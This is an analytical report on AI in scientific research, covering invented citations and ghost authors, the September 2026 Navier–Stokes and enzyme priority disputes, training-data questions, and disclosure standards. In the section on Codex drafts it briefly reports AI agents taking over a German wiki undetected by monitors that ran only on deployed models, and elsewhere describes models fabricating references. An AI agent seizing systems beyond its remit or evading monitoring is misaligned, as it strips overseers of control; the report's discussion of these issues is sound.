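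For Naddaf and Quill's analysis in Nature, a company's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious they looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. If the full sample's rate held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, in 2024 and 2025. They found nearly 300 with invented references, half of them at EMNLP 2025.

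| Publications | Share with an invented reference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) | Lancet audit |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% (1 in 458) | Lancet audit |
| Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% (1 in 277) | Lancet audit |
| All fields, five large publishers, 2025 | about 1.6% | Naddaf and Quill |
| Language-processing conferences, 2024 | about 0.3% | Sakai and colleagues |
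| Language-processing conferences, 2025 | 2.6% | Sakai and colleagues |

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that a manual check of suspicious references found 17 invented ones in the 2026 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, up from three in 2025.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much larger numbers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always made some titles impossible to find, so they counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. By August 2025 this increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimate 146,932 invented references for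 2025 in these four collections alone.

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. The audit probably found fewer mainly because it covered only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper should not have, so its figures are best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' method can't identify which individual references are fake, and it would overestimate the total if references had become harder to match for some other reason. But it is better suited than the audit to estimating the scale of the problem.

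Few of these papers have been corrected. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that only 1.6% of those flagged in the Lancet audit had been retracted or corrected, in no case because of the fake references. Journals also miss most fake references before publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. A correction can be quick when somebody complains. Cabanac reported the garbled reference in January 2026, and the dental journal corrected it in March.

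### Elena Vasquez and other invented authors

Language models also invent researchers, and they tend to reuse the same names. In August, *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) drew attention to a study of these names, *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). In response to 30 prompts for a fictional expert, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the name Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time. When asked for a pair, it often added Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of responses, and GPT models tended to use Elara Voss. Newer Claude models repeat names less often, and Opus 4.7 produced Vasquez 10% of the time.

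Brzozowski and Chung then looked for the effects in Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN that gives a genuine DOI to anything a user uploads. They searched for two journals that don't exist and found 1,655 records claiming to be papers from them. The records had publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but nearly all were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the researchers hadn't searched for her name.

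The invented names appear as authors on fake papers, not in the reference lists of real ones, and as of May 2026 the researchers had found no real paper that cited the fake ones. If an agent did cite one, the reference would pass the simplest test, because its title, author and DOI all lead to a record. The false dates could also make a fake paper appear to predate a genuine discovery.

### Who gains and who loses credit

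When a model invents a reference, whoever wrote the paper that should have been cited loses a citation. This loss is hard to count because the invented reference doesn't show which paper it replaced. It is easier to study who gains, and they tend to be people who are already prominent. Zhao and colleagues found that names in invented references on arXiv were 22.2% less likely than names in real references to match any published researcher. The researchers they did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and a slightly larger share had male names.

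The genuine references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may also be shifting credit through the real references they recommend, which far outnumber the fake ones. That is plausible, but these papers came disproportionately from people with few earlier publications, who might cite mostly well-known researchers even without a model's help.

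Fake papers can also add to real researchers' citation counts. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a group of preprints that listed nonexistent authors at real universities. A researcher suspected of benefiting from the citations denied any fraud and said he thought somebody had impersonated him.

Later papers then copy the error. Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even if it can't find the work itself. Such an entry can collect further citations, and a person or an agent that finds it may take it as proof that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers. Their method accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it would accept a fake that enough papers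 have copied.

### Whether agents with search do better

Models seem to invent fewer references when they can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2025. It counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of addresses were invented, compared with the 18% to 55% of references that models made up in 2023. The comparison is rough, since a web address isn't a full reference and the archive doesn't cover every page.

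More searching didn't always reduce the share of invented web addresses. Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, against 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounted for most of that difference. It invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has visited, but they can't confirm this from outside.

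The largest improvement came from giving the models a small program that tests whether a page loads. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the much smaller GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of addresses were still broken, because it kept proposing ones that the program had already rejected. The program doesn't catch pages that load but don't support the claim.

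Better tools haven't yet reduced the number of invented references in print. Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off in 2025. This can happen even if each model makes fewer errors, because more people use the models and some let them format or edit references without a search. Papers also take months to appear, so the proceedings and journals of early 2026 partly reflect the tools of 2025.

No comparable figure exists for references invented by the agents of late 2026. All nine agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark had internet access. GPT-6 Astra had the best integrity results, passing on 11 of 15 papers, while six agents passed on none. Much of that difference concerned whether a paper matched the agent's own code and files, and a literature search can't correct a mismatch of that kind.

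## Priority disputes between researchers and AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a discovery that closely resembled the unpublished work of researchers who had been using its products. OpenAI's discovery, announced first, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, and Anthropic's concerned a family of enzymes. A literature search could not have prevented these disputes because the researchers had not yet published their work, whereas it would have found Cohn and Miller's paper.

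### The programme that both teams built on

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to whoever settles whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A solver can prove any one of four official statements. Statements A and B are that the flow stays smooth, and C and D are that it can break down. Someone proving C or D may choose any smooth force.

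Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the winning strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were simulating possible blowups on computers and proving that the simulations' errors were too small to matter. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa introduced methods that needed no computer. He and Córdoba build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow, and combine them in a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations blow up this way, but only with a rough force.

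Infinitely many smooth functions can add up to a rough one. For example, every term of sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + … is smooth, but the steepest slope doubles from each term to the next, and the sum has no slope at any point. Each layer of the cascade needs its own smooth force, so the total force can become rough in a similar way. The remaining task was to design a cascade whose total force stays smooth.

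### From the August proof to the two releases

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, collaborated for about a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Both describe the project as personal rather than a company one. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean, a proof checker, verified the proof on 22 August. Buckmaster found the AI-written version "horrendous" to read, so the pair started rewriting it before publishing.

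OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They gave statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents, and C and D to others. They also assigned easier problems, including one on the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force.

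That success persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. It moved agents from the other problems, gave them the Euler proof, and used Codex to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. That places the start between the morning of 1 September and the morning of 2 September, which is consistent with the company's dates. Lean verification took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars.

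Meanwhile the rumours had reached Buckmaster. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge had results they would soon post. In the reply, as Buckmaster quotes it, the mathematician asked for details so that the two sides could "avoid competing", but did not mention that OpenAI's agents were already at work.

On 6 September, Bubeck wrote to Alpöge that an internal model had proved the Navier–Stokes blowup "with very little human input", and that all the academic accolades should go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI believed at the time that the pair had solved the same problem. Bubeck and a colleague then spoke to Buckmaster twice, without Alpöge, and learned that the pair's theorem was about the Euler equations.

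Both sides broadly agree that OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first and to give Buckmaster the leading role in a paper about OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster declined. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's. The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggested, since Buckmaster himself says the disputed paper would have been about OpenAI's theorem and would have followed a separate release of the Euler result.

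When Buckmaster said during the calls that he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the wording and says he withdrew it immediately, after facing what he calls "a litany of slander". No independent party has examined either man's account of the calls.

The offer of authorship was strange whichever account is right. Buckmaster had not seen the proof. Under the ICMJE criteria, he could have written the paper, approved it and taken responsibility for it, but his only contribution to the discovery was his work on a related problem. OpenAI would have gained an expert's name on its result, and readers would have thought he had found the proof.

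Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers just before midnight on 7 September because they felt they had to publish before OpenAI did. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI's announcement followed about 12 hours later. The company recognises the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a smooth force and claims Navier–Stokes for itself. The pair have never claimed the full Navier–Stokes result, only an easier version that had not yet been verified in Lean. The two sides therefore agree on who first proved each theorem but dispute how OpenAI came to prove its own.

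They also largely agree on how much people contributed, despite Bubeck's first message. Buckmaster objected that a whole team had been directing the search, and OpenAI's published account confirms this. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff to a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups". Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both descriptions can be true if the staff managed the search and left the mathematics to the agents, but "very little human input" was a poor summary of that work.

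### Whether OpenAI's method came from the pair

Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard the word "forced". He knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the problem with a smooth force, and he did not think a model would try that approach within days from the problem statement alone. But the official statement allows a force in versions C and D of the problem, and OpenAI gave those versions to some of its agents. That explains why the agents used a force, but not how they used it.

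Bubeck told reporters that the model's Euler proof used a completely different method from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The company's written account describes the proofs as significantly different. The proofs may share a strategy but differ in construction, though only a close comparison by specialists could establish this.

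Even a shared strategy would be weak evidence of a leak, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published theirs and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the most secure claim to credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves".

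If the Euler run began at the same time as the others, its 50 hours ended on 3 or 4 September, so OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes in the same days that rumours about Alpöge were spreading. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University dates the first public rumour to 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it started. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company acted on "rumors on the internet". Either Woit missed an earlier rumour, or somebody at OpenAI heard the news privately. Alpöge had received tips that information about the pair's progress had reached the company. None of this shows that OpenAI learned the pair's method. The company could answer most of these doubts by publishing what its staff heard, when they heard it and when they moved the agents.

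### The drafts in Codex

Throughout the project, Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex. On the calls, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. He accused nobody, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying, "I do not know whether our data was used".

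On 8 September, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" (data with names and other personal details removed) had helped to improve its models, though this was unlikely. The next evening, OpenAI told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

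The second statement is stronger but narrower. It goes back two months from 9 September, to about 9 July, so it covers the breakthrough of 15 August and everything after it. It does not cover Buckmaster's earlier sessions, Alpöge's prompts, or anything either man typed into another OpenAI product. Both statements can therefore be true. Any influence from the earlier drafts could have included a direction and some partial results, but not the finished proof.

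The dates matter because the new model was still in training during the run, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version partway through. The pair's verified proof was about a week old when that training began. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the date of the most recent user data used to train the model.

Information could have reached the agents in four ways, and each calls for different evidence.

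| Possible route | OpenAI's position | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read the drafts | Nobody looked at the pair's prompts | Records of who opened the accounts' data |
| Agents found the drafts during the run | The agents saw none of the work | Complete logs of the agents' searches and messages |
| The model learned from the drafts in training | First "unlikely", then "impossible" for the last two months' prompts | The accounts' plans and settings, the dates of the training data, and a search of that data for passages from the drafts |
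| Somebody told staff about the method | Staff heard only that problems had been solved | Dated internal messages and the original prompts |

Account settings matter because, according to Axios, OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. TNW reports that the agents' logs and details of which products and plans the pair used could resolve the question. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, says the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. He also acknowledges that the company's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations, and no monitor had caught an earlier incident in which agents took over a German wiki. The logs would therefore be better evidence than an assurance that the safeguards worked.

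Specialists could also compare the drafts with OpenAI's proof. Similarities would prove little if both teams could have taken the shared material from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. An unusual choice of constants or an unnecessary step that appeared in both texts but in no published paper would be much stronger evidence. Finding the drafts in the training data would show only that the model could have learned from them, which is the difficulty Miller faces with his 2016 paper. A search that found nothing would be more conclusive, since it would rule out training on the drafts themselves.

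*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that no evidence proves the pair's private work trained the model. A second complaint also lacks proof. *No. 025* (Torres, 2026) relays a report that Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun believe OpenAI's model absorbed their ChatGPT discussions about non-sofic groups, the subject of one of the August results. Torres sees a pattern in the two cases, but both are suspicions about data that nobody outside the company can inspect. They are a reason to allow an outside inspection, but do not yet establish a pattern of misuse.

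### The enzyme system that two groups found

On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA, and Claude found repeated DNA near some of them. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the system to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, which scientists first noticed as an odd pattern of similar repeats. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a very large DNA database, and that the company doesn't know what the system does.

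A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student in computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, questioned the claim that Claude had made the discovery independently. According to *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张佳欣, 2026), an article from China's Science and Technology Daily, he and his colleagues had studied related enzymes since 2022, had used Claude for research tasks over the past few years, and had given it unpublished material. It says their work clearly overlapped with Anthropic's announcement, especially on the repeats near the enzymes and on some associated molecules. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also says that the finding matched the team's work.

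Mestre, like Buckmaster, made no accusation. He cannot tell whether his work influenced the announcement and has no proof that Anthropic used it. The company replied that it had not known of any research describing the same finding and that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. It also said that Claude's distinctive contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belonged to a larger system.

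The denial about training is broader than OpenAI's first statement, but outsiders can't check it either. Testing it would require the same evidence, including which accounts Mestre's team used, what their settings allowed, and what data went into the version of Claude that did the work. Anthropic's agents searched a database, so their logs should show how they got from the DNA sequences to the repeats. A complete log would be good evidence that Claude found the pattern in the data. It would be weaker evidence of why the agents looked at those enzymes, unless it showed them searching many families without favouring this one.

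Biologists don't need logs to judge Anthropic's claim that the larger system was new. If Mestre's team had found the repeats but not the system, each side made a discovery. If the team's unpublished notes already described the system, Anthropic could still have priority as the first to publish, but it should stop presenting Claude as the only discoverer. In either case, the company could now acknowledge the earlier work without admitting that Claude had learned from it.

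### What a rumour is worth

OpenAI's staff could have benefited from the rumour without knowing anything about Buckmaster and Alpöge's method. Suppose that an attempt on a famous problem costs a company 5 million dollars and that success is worth 100 million. If the company gives its model a 2% chance, the expected return is 2 million, which is less than the cost, so the attempt isn't worth making. If it then hears that a rival's model has solved such a problem, it might raise its estimate to 30%. The expected return is then 30 million, and the attempt is worth making.

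Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks whether mathematics is now like computer security, where the rumour of an unrepaired flaw may be enough for someone to find it. Anyone who hears the rumour can now set agents to look for the flaw.

The September rumour was inaccurate. Nobody had solved two Millennium problems, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved even one. The rumour still prompted OpenAI to try, and the attempt succeeded. According to OpenAI, the rumour did not point to Navier–Stokes. The company says it tried every open Millennium problem and narrowed its search only after its agents had solved the Euler problem.

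The source of a rumour that doesn't include the method should get an acknowledgment but not a share of the priority. For example, Galileo heard in 1609 that somebody in the Netherlands had built a tube that made distant things look near, and he worked out how to make one. When he published his observations, he told his readers about the report. OpenAI did much the same when it said that a rumour had prompted its work and named the two people behind the rumour. The source deserves more if the rumour includes the method. If somebody had told OpenAI to try a cascade of layers with a smooth force, the paper should have credited that idea like any other.

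Acknowledgment does not repair the damage to trust. Mathematicians could once safely say at a conference that they were close to a result, because few rivals could catch up in the weeks it took to write the paper. OpenAI's agents needed four days to catch up, and researchers who expect this will hide their topic as well as their method. Strevens argues that the priority rule is useful because it spreads effort out, but rumours draw effort to problems that somebody is about to finish.

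### First proof, first release or first understanding

Priority could go to whoever first has a proof, whoever first publishes one, or whoever first produces an argument that other people can follow. The September results had these dates:

| Result | Proof found | Released or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Euler blowup with a smooth force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 15 August | 7 September |
| Euler blowup without a force (OpenAI) | about 3 to 5 September | 8 September |
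| Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force (OpenAI) | 5 September | 8 September |

Each theorem has the same winner whether priority goes to the first proof or the first release. The choice would have mattered if OpenAI's agents had also proved the forced Euler result and the company had published it on 6 September, because the pair's proof would then have been three weeks older than the one on record.

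Crediting whoever proves a result first would be fairer to careful authors, but other people have to be able to check the date of the proof. A company with complete logs could claim that one of its agents had proved almost any result months earlier, and a researcher with a notebook could make the same claim, though less convincingly. The traditional rule of crediting the first publication avoids these disputes because publication dates are public, and it rewards people for sharing what they know. It also pressures researchers to publish quickly. In September, Buckmaster published a paper he was ashamed of instead of spending weeks on a readable one, as he had wanted to.

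Computer-checked proofs make a compromise possible. On 22 August the pair could have posted a dated cryptographic hash of their Lean file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Nobody could have worked out the theorem from the hash, so it would not have started a rumour by itself. When they later published the file, anyone could have confirmed that they had it in August. To preserve the incentive to publish, a journal or mathematical society could let such a claim lapse after, say, six months. This would work much less well in biology, because a dated file would show what Mestre's team believed in 2024 but not whether they were right.

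Another option is to give priority to the first argument that people understand, since a proof nobody can read adds little to what mathematicians know. But understanding has no clear date, because specialists may follow an argument months before anyone else does, and experts disagree about whether they have understood it. This rule would also let a good expositor take priority from the people who made the discovery. It seems better to give priority for the theorem to whoever first proved it in a form that others can check, and to treat a clear explanation as a separate achievement with its own authors. Fields that value only the proof would have to start valuing explanation too, because people increasingly do the explaining when they work with agents.

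### What a company owes its users

A company that supplies research tools and runs its own research agents has a conflict of interest. A scientist who reviews a rival's manuscript has the same conflict and is expected to declare it or step aside. Axios asks what happens when the company that provides the tools can draw on far more resources than its customers. In September, Buckmaster was paying for Codex while the company that supplies it was racing him.

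The workable duty for an AI company is to keep its own research separate from its customers' work, so that research staff cannot see that work and research models don't learn from it without permission. The company can't simply promise to avoid its users' problems, because it would have to look at their work to know what those problems are. OpenAI could have known that Buckmaster was close to a result only by reading his sessions, which he did not want. The company must also be able to prove the separation, since users can't check it themselves.

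An AI company also owes researchers a plain explanation of how it uses their data. Willison complains that he doesn't know what companies mean when they say they use customers' data to "improve model performance". He asks how likely it is that partial work on a Millennium problem would help a later model solve the problem for somebody else. Removing names from the data does not address this concern. De-identification protects patients because the name is the sensitive part of a patient's record, but for a mathematician the sensitive part is the idea. Removing her name leaves the idea in the data and deletes the information that anyone would need to credit her.

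Permission to train on a user's data doesn't settle who should get credit. The user may have agreed to the terms, just as a programmer who chooses the MIT licence agrees to let others reuse her code. But if a model then produces the user's unpublished lemma in a company's paper, and the company learns that the lemma is the user's, the paper should credit the user even though the company broke no contract.

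A user who asks whether her work contributed to a result should get a specific answer that gives the product, dates and training runs it covers. OpenAI's second statement came close to this, but only after the dispute had become international news. A company that receives a letter like Buckmaster's while its agents are working on the same problem should disclose that work in its first reply. Asking him for details without disclosing it was likely to look like an attempt to gather information, whatever its purpose.

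Some scientists now limit their use of AI to protect their research. 张佳欣 reports that Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at Münster, uses AI only to find errors in her code, after replacing variable names with generic labels. Samuel Mehr, a cognitive scientist in Auckland, forbids his students to upload protected information to commercial models and advises them against using the models at any stage of their research. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, warns that opting out of training may not keep information safe. Even avoiding the systems altogether may not, because a colleague or a reviewer of a confidential application can upload the work. These precautions are understandable, but scientists who take them give up tools that their competitors use.

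### Proposals for showing how a result was reached

Within days of the announcement, several people and organisations asked for more information about how the proof was produced. Woit suggests that when a company announces a proof, people should ask exactly how it was done, as well as whether it is correct. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian mathematician, objects that the title page of OpenAI's paper lists "OpenAI" as the only author, so readers can't tell who supplied the strategy, the intermediate steps and the final argument. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and raises similar questions about authorship and credit.

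Nature's editorial of 16 September asked AI companies to work with the scientific community to develop a reliable and transparent way of recognising contributions. It also called for independent verification, more openness about the research process and proper acknowledgment of earlier work. Lean already provides most of the verification in mathematics, but as the mathematician Olga Holtz wrote that week, it "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". Both September cases lacked openness about the process. Of the editorial's requests, companies have most reason to resist this one, because logs of 10,000 agents would reveal much about how an unreleased system works. An independent reviewer who could read the logs in confidence and publish only the findings would address much of that concern. A company with something to hide could still refuse, so the proposal will probably need support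 from journals and prize committees that can decline to recognise results without such a review.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised a broader objection on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his posts, which used the Navier-Stokes problem to show how an AI solution could harm a field. He imagined a company solving it with an autonomous system and enormous computing power, but keeping the process secret. The problem would technically be solved, but mathematics would gain almost nothing. Tao has elsewhere compared the Millennium problems to lighthouses that attract the efforts of human scientists. If most of a problem's value lies in the methods people develop while working on it, a private solution removes a reason to develop those methods without sharing the ones the company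 used.

The real event only partly matched his scenario. OpenAI published a written proof and a summary of its process, and the strategy came from papers that specialists can read. The answer itself was also informative, since Córdoba says nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity ten years ago. But the agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, and their failed attempts may have contained ideas that other mathematicians could use. Tao's argument would be a reason to publish those records even if nobody had suspected a leak. Torres also reports that 25 Fields Medal winners made a related complaint in a declaration that month, calling AI companies' pursuit of benchmarks "severely misaligned" with the aims of mathematics.

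### Arriving first without a leak

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, thinks that scientists will keep having this experience even if agents never see their private data. He thinks published knowledge is enough for agents to keep making discoveries, and that as their reasoning improves, they will often find an answer before the scientists looking for it. 张佳欣 reports that OpenAI declined to comment on this prediction and that Anthropic did not respond.

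OpenAI's Euler result supports him. If Bubeck's description is right, about 100 agents took about two days to solve a version of the problem that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved, and they used different means. The pair's drafts could hardly have supplied that proof. The result makes it much easier to believe that the agents could have worked out the Navier–Stokes proof unaided, though it doesn't show that they did.

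Coincidences will also become common because companies try so many problems. Suppose that for one in twenty of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October, some user of its products had unpublished work on the same question. That would produce about 36 overlaps even if nothing had leaked. Each of those users would see a striking resemblance to her own work and might reasonably suspect that the model had learned from it. As agents improve, resemblance alone will therefore become weaker evidence of a leak, and a researcher whose work did leak will find it harder to convince anyone. Good logs would be as useful to companies that did nothing wrong as to her.

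Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, adds that agents are still poor at asking the questions that lead to discoveries, and that scientists remain essential for choosing hypotheses and directions. This may not hold for long, since the agents at Purdue chose their own problems, but it describes September's result fairly well. The Clay Institute posed the question, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa found the direction years before any agent followed it. They had published their work, so both teams could cite it and did not have to argue about where it came from.

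## Disclosing what the agent did, in papers and in code

OpenAI published a summary of how its agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof, but mathematicians asked for more detail. An ordinary paper usually discloses what the agent did in one or two sentences. Whether that is enough depends on what the reader wants to know.

### What readers use a statement for

Some readers want to judge whether a result is reliable, and they need details such as the model's version, its instructions and the number of attempts. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, a consultation draft by Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), proposes that authors should disclose a use of AI if a reader or reviewer in their field would reasonably need to know about it to understand how the research was done or to assess the result.

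A hiring committee deciding how much credit to give needs to know who had the main idea, and the model's version hardly matters. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and crediting people for the rest, such as choosing the problem or making the decisive observation. Guo therefore wants authors to disclose what they used AI for, such as counterexample search or proof repair, rather than which products they used.

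An editor investigating an error needs to know who checked the faulty part, and she can't learn that from a statement that "the authors" take responsibility for everything.

In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts argues that saying GPT-6 Pro proved three lemmas assigns credit but doesn't describe a method. She wants mathematicians to report which models they tried, how often each found the key idea, what the work cost, and which strategies and papers they suggested to the model, and to share the full transcripts. If they report that a model found the idea in one session out of fifty, readers learn how reliably it did so, which they can't learn from the proof. Only the original mathematicians can supply some of this information, because later models may learn the proof from the published paper, and then nobody can repeat the test.

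### One paper at three levels of detail

Suppose a doctoral student and her supervisor publish a study of whether new cycle lanes reduced injuries. The student chose the question. An agent searched the literature, proposed comparing cities with and without new lanes, cleaned the hospital records, wrote the code, ran the analysis in 30 variants and drafted the text. The student tested the code and reran the main analysis, and her supervisor compared the references with the original papers. Nobody checked the cleaning, in which the agent dropped 6% of the records. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) uses the term "vibe researching" for work like this, in which a person supplies the idea and judges the results while agents do most of the rest.

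A brief acknowledgement that AI tools assisted with the analysis and writing would be true, but it would fit any amount of AI involvement, as Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. From that wording alone, readers couldn't distinguish their paper from one whose authors did the analysis themselves and asked a chatbot about one statistical test.

A table of tasks gives much more information and takes perhaps half an hour to write. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes standard categories for what AI contributed, with a named human responsible for verifying each contribution. Many journals already publish each author's part under the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a list of 14 roles designed for people. The table below compares the two for the cycle-lane paper.

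| Task | Mo's category | Nearest CRediT role | Who did it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | – | Conceptualization | Student | – |
| Searching the literature | Literature review | None | Agent | Supervisor (references only) |
| Choosing the comparison | Experimental design | Methodology | Agent | Student |
| Cleaning the records | Data analysis | Data curation | Agent | Nobody |
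| Writing the code | Code generation | Software | Agent | Student |
| Running 30 variants | Data analysis | Formal analysis | Agent | Student (one variant) |
| Drafting the text | Writing assistance | Writing – original draft | Agent | Both authors |

CRediT has a validation role, but it records only that somebody validated something. Mo's scheme links each check to a specific contribution, which is what the editor needs. CRediT is better at separating data curation from formal analysis. Mo's example categories would combine the cleaning and the analysis, so the student could honestly say she had checked "data analysis". Weaver and colleagues propose 18 categories that keep these tasks separate, though none of them fits proving a theorem. A good compromise would be to use CRediT's roles, add one for literature searches, and include a column for who checked the work.

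The "Nobody" cell is the most useful one in the table, because the student would probably notice it while filling in the form and could then check the cleaning before submitting the paper.

A full provenance record would also include the prompts, outputs, times and settings. Mo wants research tools to capture these automatically, because nobody can reconstruct thousands of decisions afterwards. For the cycle-lane paper, the record would show that the published analysis was one of 30. If the lanes had no effect and the 30 variants were independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Variants run on the same data aren't independent, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Mo cites an evaluation of two AI scientist systems that found this kind of selection and other faults. Readers could easily miss these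 faults if they saw only the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them.

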